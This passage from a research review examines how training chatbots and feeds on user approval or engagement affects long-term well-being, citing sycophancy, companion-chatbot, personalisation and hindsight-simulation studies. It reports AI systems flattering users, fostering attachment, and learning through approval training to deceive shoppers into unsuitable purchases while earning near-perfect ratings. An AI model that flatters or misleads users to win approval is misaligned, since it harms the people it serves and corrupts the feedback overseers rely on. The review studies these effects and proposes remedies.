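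Cheng and colleagues measured what people thought and intended immediately after a single session, so the results do not show whether anyone's relationship suffered. They also compared approval with disapproval, so criticism from one model could account for part of the difference. They had looked for a neutral version, but people often interpreted neutral replies as agreement.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) partly filled both gaps. They compared a sycophantic version of GPT-4o with a neutral one that presented several perspectives. They used a second pass to remove leftover praise from the neutral version's answers. In their main experiment, they assigned 1,364 American adults to one of these versions, a third that challenged them, or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks about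 personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

After each session, people with the sycophantic version felt more understood, found the conversation more helpful and were in a better mood than people with the neutral version. Over the three weeks, however, they were less satisfied with their real social interactions, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. Researchers conventionally call a difference of this size small (Cohen's d, the gap divided by the spread of people's scores, was 0.20). People with the sycophantic version also came 0.37 points closer to preferring the AI over friends and family for advice (d = 0.19).

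They did not spend less time with others, and their general mood over the study did not differ from that of the other AI groups. The change in satisfaction was therefore in how people judged their relationships, at least over three weeks. The researchers also chose topics where agreement could do harm, which made harmful effects more likely.

A separate experiment bears on OpenAI's plan to let people choose among personalities. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three versions without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to choose it because they felt understood rather than because its advice was more useful. Offering a choice may respect what people want without reducing sycophancy much.

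### Advice that people follow

Advice can also be sound and widely followed without making people feel better. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked 2,302 British people to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests.

Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Among those who had described their problem as very severe, 62% followed the advice. Giving the model personal details about the user raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

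Discussing a problem temporarily lowered people's well-being compared with chatting about hobbies, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. The dip alone would be a poor reason to judge the conversation a failure, because talking about a difficult problem can be unpleasant and still help. Yet a reward based on mood at the end of the session would steer the assistant towards hobbies. By contrast, *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that people were happier just after short chats with a chatbot than after writing in a journal about the same topics, but such ratings measure only how people felt at the time.

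The control group in Luettgau and colleagues' trial also talked to an AI, so the trial does not show that AI advice is useless. Both kinds of conversation might have helped, or neither. A single session is also a small intervention. People who received personalised advice later reported higher well-being than those who received general advice, which is some evidence that personalising advice helps.

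*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) examined personalisation over a longer period, asking 992 people to talk to a chatbot about relationships every day for five days. One version of the chatbot had access to earlier conversations, another had the user's answers to a detailed questionnaire, and a third had no information about the user.

As the days passed, people felt closer to all three versions of the chatbot and found them more useful. Personalisation did not add to either effect. At first it made people less willing to take the chatbot's advice, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations, though the group with questionnaire-based answers gradually caught up with the group without personalisation. People who used the version with memory or the version without personalisation became less comfortable asking other people for advice. Those who used the questionnaire version did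 not, and they ended the study significantly more comfortable asking experts than the group without personalisation.

These results suggest that personal information is less powerful than many people fear, but they do not contradict the targeting that Williams and colleagues found. Akbulut and colleagues gave a model facts about its users and told it to tailor its advice, but they did not train it to discover which facts predict approval. Williams and colleagues' simulated model learned to mislead 2% of its users through that kind of training.

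### Companions and conversation length

Companion chatbots sharpen the conflict because people use them mainly for company, so a longer conversation can look like more of what they came for. Chai Research, which runs such an app, published its method in 2023. Robert Irvine and colleagues trained a reward model on signs of engagement, such as whether users continued the conversation. The chatbot then drafted several replies and sent the one with the highest score. In live tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%. Williams and colleagues cite Chai as a company that already trains on data from its deployed chatbots.

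Longer chats are as ambiguous as longer sessions in a feed. A trial would have to measure both enjoyment and attachment over time to interpret them.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 2,028 British adults. They adjusted the internal activity of a Llama model to make it warmer and more inclined to build a relationship, or colder and more formal. Participants talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

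In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings had fallen for the relationship-seeking versions and risen for the colder ones. First-session ratings resemble the comparisons developers usually train on, and they would have overstated the relationship-seeking versions' later advantage.

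However, people who used the relationship-seeking versions showed more attachment. They were sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this gap widened over the month. They were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Yet after four weeks, their emotional and social health was no different from that of people who used the colder versions.

Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less. They found this pattern in 23% of participants. About one more person showed it for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one. Another 45% of participants came to like the AI more as they grew more attached, which could simply be a good experience. The effects peaked at moderate warmth, so a developer seeking to maximise attachment would not make the chatbot as affectionate as possible.

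People assigned to discuss emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to discuss politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. They were no worse off than people who had talked to an AI only once, though this comparison was not randomised. The political conversations may therefore have helped more than the emotional ones did harm.

In a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Cathy Fang, Auren Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT daily by text or voice and to have different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with others. But participants chose how long to talk, so the trial can't show that heavier use caused these differences. Lonely people may have talked more. Voice at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence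 compared with text, but the advantage faded among heavy users.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed American users of Character.AI, an app where people chat with AI characters, and 439 of them answered a second survey. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, and spending less time with other people in person accounted for part of the link. About a quarter of the 439 had stopped using chatbots by the second survey, but the analysis included them, so the results don't reflect only the people who stayed. Following people over time helps show which came first, but a collapsing social life could still lead someone both to turn to a companion and to feel worse.

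The trials differ in what they can say about approval and benefit:

| Study | Length | Momentary approval or feeling | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | One session | Quality, trust, intention to return | None |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Three weeks | Helpfulness, mood, feeling understood | Satisfaction with social life |
| Luettgau and colleagues | One session, follow-up after two to three weeks | Mood and well-being after the talk | Following advice, well-being |
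| Akbulut and colleagues | Five days | Closeness, usefulness | Comfort asking people for advice |
| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks | Engagingness, likeability, mood | Attachment, emotional and social health |
| Fang and colleagues | Four weeks | None discussed here | Loneliness, dependence, socialising |

### What companies have reason to do

The researchers in these trials made their models flattering, warm or personalised by means other than training on participants' approval, then measured the effects. Separate experiments therefore support the two steps from approval to harm: training on exploitable ratings can make a model sycophantic or deceptive, and sycophantic models can earn better ratings while leaving people slightly worse off in some respects. OpenAI's update is the real case closest to the first step, but OpenAI did not report how its users fared afterwards.

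Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy because it attracts users. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that companies rarely observe whether a conversation later helped the user, while pricing and retention targets reward continued use. Neither group shows how a particular company sets its rewards.

Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour and found that it rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. Training on user approval could explain the rise, but so could deliberate decisions to make assistants friendlier.

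Companies sometimes have an incentive to correct a model that users like. OpenAI withdrew a model that its test users had liked within days of releasing it, with some damage to its reputation, after the model's flattery became obvious enough for people to complain. A company would have much less reason to act if a companion gradually made its users reluctant to leave, or if an assistant misled only a few users, because people might never complain.

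## Measuring lasting benefit and training for it

A company can't rely on complaints to learn whether its product helps people, and return visits are ambiguous evidence. The table lists six other signals, roughly from fastest and cheapest to slowest and most expensive.

| Signal | What it captures | Who answers | How it can mislead or be gamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit controls, such as "show less" | What someone wants to see from now on | The few users who bother | Groups can press the buttons together to bury posts they oppose |
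| Item surveys, extended by prediction | A judgement of one item just after seeing it | A random sample, minus those who ignore the question | The company can pick wording that produces the answers it wants |
| Regret surveys | Whether people wish they had acted differently | People the company can still reach | A system can prevent regret by hiding better alternatives |
| Feedback once consequences are known | Whether a decision worked out | People who acted on the advice | A system can favour choices whose failures are hard to notice |
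| Validated well-being scales | Mood, loneliness or satisfaction over weeks | Volunteers who stay in a study | Participants may guess the hoped-for answer |
| Long experiments with an untreated group | The difference the product made | Everyone assigned, if they can be followed | The company can report only the outcomes that improved |

### What the signals can tell a company

Because pressing a button takes effort, people rarely use controls, but when they do, it is a fairly clear signal of what they want. When Facebook added "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons to its feed, the data were so sparse that Meta (2022) had to train a model to predict people's preferences from them. Cunningham and colleagues report that one platform raised participation as much as tenfold by making controls more prominent. Defaults can matter even more. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of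 people hid like counts when they had to opt in, but 35% left them hidden when hiding was the default. Neither figure measures how many people would be better off without like counts.

The results of item surveys depend heavily on wording. Staff at several platforms told the workshop that people rarely give anything but a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is a low bar. YouTube has used a scale that runs from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with three favourable options in between. Companies can also choose a question because of the results they expect it to give. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. A survey chosen this way makes users appear to support a decision the company had already made.

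Regret surveys are taken later than ratings, so they can reveal disappointments that ratings miss. They work best when they focus on a particular decision. Akbulut and colleagues, for instance, asked whether people regretted disclosing personal information to the chatbot. But people can't regret a mistake they never discover, and they sometimes regret good decisions that turned out badly, such as leaving an umbrella at home because a sound forecast predicted dry weather.

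Users' later actions can supply feedback without a survey. A user may politely thank an assistant and then buy nothing, return the item or cancel the booking. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of small language models that learn from their users, suggests using such actions as signals because they "carry no courtesy". It also recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result. That rule would exclude thanks from someone whose booking had silently failed. A company could still game a measure based on returns by making it harder to return items.

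People answer well-being scales about their lives rather than the product, so a company needs a comparison group to tell whether its product caused a change. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to either use a well-being app called Flourish or join a waiting list. After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive mood than those on the waiting list (d = 0.33), but the groups did not differ significantly in depression, anxiety or stress.

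Loneliness fell in both the app group and the waiting-list group, but faster with the app, so a before-and-after comparison of app users alone would have overstated the app's effect. Mindfulness held steady with the app but declined on the waiting list, so the same comparison would have missed that benefit. The trial can't separate the effect of the app's content from the effect of receiving some kind of support, and three of its six authors had ties to the company that makes the app.

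People also recover on their own. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), one month after a single session with a chatbot, participants' distress had fallen by 9.84 points, compared with 7.26 points in the control group. The control group therefore improved roughly three-quarters as much without the chatbot. The chatbot's advantage was smaller after a month than after a week.

### Why long experiments often find nothing

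Changes to a feed usually move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. By a standard rule of thumb, a trial needs about 15.7/d² people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations:

d = 0.05: about 6,300 people per group

d = 0.01: about 157,000 people per group

In 2018, Facebook used a survey of 100,000 people to test a major change to its ranking. It found no difference in general well-being between people who had the new ranking and a group that had gone six months without it. This does not rule out effects on some users, since an average effect of 1% could be an effect of 10% on a tenth of them and none on the rest. Such a test also cannot detect effects that reach both groups, for example when publishers change what they write to suit the new ranking.

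Long studies also lose participants. Only 439 of the 1,182 people in *Living with AI Companions* answered the second survey, about a year after the first. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but such corrections rely on assumptions about the people who didn't answer. Researchers also know little about how long a study should run. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025), written by a team building a news recommender for research, found almost no published work on how long a change takes to affect users' experience or how long the effect lasts.

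### Training a chatbot on hindsight

Waiting months for an outcome is impractical if a developer needs thousands of comparisons. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulate the outcome instead, using a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS).

Their starting point is that a rating at the end of a conversation reflects what the user expects to happen. A shopper who needs a television with 8K resolution will be pleased with a chatbot that claims to have found one, until the television arrives. Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways to value a conversation:

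foresight value = the utility the user expects, given what they now believe

hindsight value = the utility a separate model of the world predicts, given what the user does

A chatbot can raise the first by making the user too optimistic, but it can raise the second only by changing what the user does, because the model that predicts the outcome is not given the chatbot's claims.

In the main test, a chatbot could see the features and prices of three products, while the shopper had to ask about them. Training went as follows:

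1. A simulated shopper with a requirement, such as 8K resolution, talks to the chatbot.
2. The shopper buys one of the three products or nothing.
3. A language model acting as the world model works out the consequence, such as whether the purchase meets the requirement.
4. A simulated judge sees two such interactions, including their consequences, and picks the better one.
5. These choices train the chatbot.

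The baseline, ordinary RLHF, left out the third step, so the judge chose based only on the conversation. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters played the shopper, the judge and the world model. Each task had 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,200 scenarios for testing.

The researchers could calculate how well each shopper had really done:

- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1.
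- Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid.

If two televisions meet the requirement and cost $1,000 and $1,500, buying the dearer one scores 0.67.

The researchers trained the chatbot, Llama-2-7B, with two algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses a reward model, and direct preference optimization (DPO) learns directly from the comparisons. Ratings below run from −1 to 1.

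| Training | Simulated shoppers' rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback, PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, PPO | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, PPO, with the chatbot's own model predicting outcomes | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Immediate feedback, DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Hindsight, DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A true utility of −0.71 means at least 71% of shoppers bought something that failed their requirement, yet their ratings were almost perfect. Ratings rose and utility fell as training on immediate feedback continued. Simulated restaurant recommendations and course advice showed the same pattern.

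Liang and colleagues then tested two trained versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people, half using each version. Participants chose what to ask about, and the chatbot answered from a prepared set of responses. After deciding what to buy, participants rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

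| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have thought the two chatbots equally good.

How far ahead does the simulation have to go? If it covers N steps, the error in comparing two policies' total utility is at most

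γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 when the judge is given only the conversation, and it falls to about 1.1 after 20 simulated steps and about 0.05 after 50. The limit covers only what the simulation leaves out, not mistakes in the outcomes it includes.

Liang and colleagues argue that such mistakes are relatively harmless because the chatbot can't influence them, and the positive result with the smaller world model supports this. But a consistent mistake would still teach the chatbot to give bad advice. If the world model overestimated how often extended warranties pay off, training would favour recommending them.

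The shopping task was also well suited to the method, since a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. People who bought nothing learned nothing more, so they couldn't regret it if the chatbot had talked them out of a good television. And the method assumes that the user's preferences stay fixed. It corrects false expectations, but like final reward, it could still favour converting Bob.

Training on shopping carried over somewhat to other tasks. Average accuracy on a set of hallucination tests was 44% for the original Llama-3-8B, 43% after RLHF and 50% after RLHS. On a measure of how far answers shifted to suit the user's stated preferences, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685. The score rose to 0.700 with RLHF and was slightly better than the original, at 0.667, with RLHS.

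### Surveys in live recommenders

Companies can't easily simulate whether a video improved someone's evening, so they have mostly used surveys. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes EASQ, a system at Kuaishou that shows viewers the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" and lets them answer "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain" with one tap. The question appears on about 0.5% of views, and viewers answer it fewer than 2% of the times it appears, which gives less than one answer per 10,000 views.

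If engineers mixed these answers into the usual training data, they would have little influence compared with the clicks and watch times. EASQ therefore has a small set of extra parameters that only survey answers can change. The main ranking model uses what those parameters learn, and an additional training term, adapted from DPO, moves its rankings towards the videos people said they were satisfied with.

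In a seven-day live test on one of two feeds, the questionnaire's satisfaction measure rose by 0.93% and dissatisfaction fell by 0.65%. Watch time rose by 0.56%, and a seven-day retention measure rose by 0.042%. Results on the other feed were similar. A week is too short to show whether people's satisfaction lasted.

Li and colleagues checked the questionnaire by showing that people watched and liked the videos they called satisfying more than their own average. This suggests that people answered sincerely. But the most valuable answers are those that contradict behaviour, such as "dissatisfied" from someone who watched to the end. Checking that answers generally agree with behaviour does not show whether these answers are reliable.

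Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a similar survey, which asks Facebook users how well a short video matches their interests on a scale from 1 to 5. When the company's earlier rules for identifying people's interests predicted a match, they were right only 48.3% of the time. A small model trained on survey answers raised this to 63.2%. Meta now uses the model's score to give promising videos a modest boost in the ranking and to demote poor matches.

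In tests on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Retention also improved, though Meta gives no figure. But a video can match a user's interests without benefiting them. Someone trying to give up gambling could truthfully answer that a betting video matches their interests very well.

Negative feedback can also help. Cunningham and colleagues describe a 2022 Facebook analysis in which the company used signals such as closing a post to predict what people would dislike. Adding this prediction to the ranking raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3% and reduced viral inflammatory posts by 8–10%.

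Companies have more reason to deploy and publicise changes that pass their retention tests, so these examples may make surveys look better for business than they are. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models had predicted long-term retention but others had not. The term "satisfaction" also remains ambiguous. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), which builds on EASQ and aims to correct bias in satisfaction data, reports gains in what it calls satisfaction metrics, but the live measures it lists are retention, viewing and interactions such as likes.

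Researchers outside the companies have tested other signals. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to test alternative feeds with 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. One group kept the normal feeds. The others each got one of five alternatives, which included promoting posts that might appeal to both political sides and adding news from reliable outlets.

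Averaged over the five feeds, active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by about 0.03 standard deviations, a small benefit to society. The feeds had no detectable effect on well-being, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants may have seen ordinary feeds on their phones, which would have diluted any effect.

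### An opt-in mode for well-being

Chat assistants could offer users a choice of objective. In their International Conference on Machine Learning position paper, *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose that every provider offer at least one widely accessible mode trained and tested for long-term well-being. This mode would be for personal matters such as relationships and hard decisions, while user approval would remain a reasonable objective for tasks like coding and summarising.

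A provider would have to make choices that training on approval currently settles by default. It would have to decide how far ahead to measure outcomes, extending the horizon from the end of a reply to outcomes days or weeks later, such as regret and progress towards a goal. It would also have to decide whose interests count. Besides considering the user's interests, the mode would set limits on harm to other people and check whether some groups get more flattery or more criticism than others.

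Finally, the user would choose the assistant's role. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks a problem through with them, and a coach challenges them when it matters. Current assistants mostly act as concierges, even for people who wanted a coach.

Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of training signal, from least to most expensive. The first scores single replies for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider someone else's perspective. The second uses a model trained to predict, partway through a conversation, how things will turn out. The third compares whole conversations by their eventual results, which requires following up with people.

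Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous signals from a romantic interest. "They're probably just busy" may be a fine answer once, but repeated over several weeks it can delay an honest assessment of the situation. Nobody could detect that effect by rating a single reply.

### Is it paternalistic?

An assistant that pursues someone's long-term good may override what they want. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks what should happen when an AI system's view of a person's flourishing conflicts with their stated preferences, and who has the right to define flourishing. Candidates include the individual, their community, the company and democratic institutions.

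Anderson and colleagues reply that the user chooses the mode and the role, can leave at any time, and can overrule the assistant. When the assistant disagrees, it should briefly explain why, citing the user's own goals or evidence. They concede that defaults and labels can still steer people, and recommend auditing these too.

The concierge role suits people who want only what they asked for, provided that it really does leave them alone. If a woman wants help with an angry email to her sister, a concierge drafts it and stops. But the proposal also has well-being modes watch for patterns such as repeated reassurance-seeking or growing distress, then point them out. It doesn't specify whether a user who picks the concierge role within the mode can turn this off. If she can't, she may still get coaching she didn't ask for.

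If users have to turn the mode on themselves, it may also miss many of the people it is meant to help. Few users change optional settings, and more than half of the participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment preferred to continue with the sycophantic assistant. Making the mode the default would reach far more people, as it did with hidden like counts, but would weaken the claim that they chose it.

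Giving Alice the right to overrule the coach brings back the conflict between her wishes. If she picks the coach in the spring and can switch to the concierge in one tap on Friday night, the mode hardly limits her freedom, but it may not help her much either. It would help more if she had chosen in advance to have switches take effect the next day, but a company that imposed this delay would need a better justification than her choice of mode.

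### When the promised benefit never comes

A coach can also be wrong. Suppose it gives a user ten weeks of unpleasant exercises that reduce their comfort by 1 unit each week, for a possible gain worth 20 units. The programme is worthwhile on average only if it works more than half the time.

Suppose the programme works for 40 users in every 100, and the company sends everyone a follow-up survey. If 80% of those it helped reply, but only 20% of those it didn't help, the company receives 32 good reports and 12 bad ones. It concludes that the programme works 73% of the time and is worth (32/44) × 20 − 10 ≈ 4.5 to the average user. The true figure is 0.4 × 20 − 10 = −2. A model trained on these replies would keep recommending the exercises, and its explanation that they are in the user's interest would match what it had learned.

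The right to leave protects users less here than it does against unwanted advice, because someone who has accepted that discomfort is part of getting better will see each bad week as progress. Most of the improvement in the breakup trial suggests that even the 40 who improved might have done so anyway.

Anderson and colleagues call for follow-ups and for repeating evaluations after each major update, but they set no rule for when a coach should give up. One possible rule is that the coach must state at the start what should improve and by when, count the discomfort as a harm, and recommend stopping if the improvement does not appear. The company would also need a randomly chosen group that does not get the programme, and it would have to follow up the people who quit. Anderson and colleagues accept that measuring outcomes this way raises privacy concerns and want it to be opt-in and minimal,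 although that makes unrepresentative replies more likely.

### When helping people pays

Serving users better sometimes makes more money, after a delay. Cunningham and colleagues give two examples. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook removed some quality rules, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active.

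Platforms usually test a new feature for one or two weeks before launch. In a test that short, YouTube's change would have looked like a mistake and Facebook's removal of its rules like an improvement. Longer tests would help companies find such cases, but because these tests measure activity, they still can't detect a benefit that leads people to use the product less.

How a company earns its money affects what it does about those benefits:

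- **Advertising** brings in more as people spend more time on the product. Advertisers may also object to appearing beside low-quality posts, which gives the company some reason to limit them.
- **Usage-based pricing** rewards longer and more frequent conversations, as Anderson and colleagues point out, even when the user would be better off with fewer.
- **A flat subscription** earns nothing extra from a longer conversation, and each reply costs computing power. The company still needs people to renew, so it has reason to make them feel that they need the product.

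Suppose Alice pays $20 a month for an assistant that teaches her to plan her own meals. If she learns in two months and cancels, the company earns $40. If she still depends on the assistant after a year, the company earns $240. To make up the difference after cancelling, she would have to bring in five other customers who each stay for two months. That may happen with a problem people like to talk about, such as cooking, but it is less likely with debt or loneliness.

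Job-matching services show this conflict especially clearly. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) describes a live experiment on Wantedly Visit, a recruitment platform, with a recommender designed to keep users from leaving. Previously active users counted as lost if they did not return during the test, which ran from 10 November to 8 December 2025. Someone who found a job in early November and stopped looking therefore also counted as lost. The experiment also tracked whether companies left the platform, but that would not correct this mistake, whereas asking departing users whether they had found work would.

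### A standard for long-term user value

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) proposes that platforms aim for long-term value instead of short-term engagement. It defines this value by people's deliberate, forward-looking preferences, and leaves each platform to decide how to serve them.

The standard ranks the evidence a platform may use. Controls and settings come first, because users state their preferences directly through them. Where those are missing, surveys and the accounts people choose to follow can serve as indicators. Predictions based on controls or surveys are a reasonable alternative for users who have given no explicit answer. A platform may also ask a small group of users to deliberate at length, then apply the group's conclusions more widely. Engagement alone is never sufficient evidence.

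The platform fails the standard if a meaningful number of users regret the time they spend on it or report losing control over that time. External surveys could check this without relying on the company to assess itself.

By this test, the surveys at Kuaishou and Meta improve on watch time but fall somewhat short, because people answer them about a single video moments after watching it. Someone who is satisfied at midnight may regret watching by morning. The standard's preference for controls is also debatable, since the few people who use them may want different things from everyone else. A standard based on what people want, even after careful thought, also does not show whether getting it improved their lives.

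### Rules on engagement-driven design

EU law addresses some of these problems. The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, bars online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce serious risks to people's physical and mental well-being, and offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm.

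These rules concern harm and choice, so a platform can comply without showing that anyone benefits. A feed without profiling is often chronological or based on popularity, so it isn't designed around what a particular person would want on reflection. The AI Act's ban fits deliberate deception better than a feed that wastes a little of each user's time.

In the US, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in general, while several states have rules for particular products. New York and California passed laws in 2024 that restrict personalised "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents. New York left important details to its attorney general, and the industry group NetChoice challenged California's law in court. In 2025 California also passed a law on companion chatbots. It requires operators to remind users they know to be minors that they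 are talking to an AI and should take a break, at least every three hours during long conversations.

As in the earlier model of a feed, a break may help someone who is continuing on impulse but not someone who is enjoying the conversation, and a three-hour rule applies to both.
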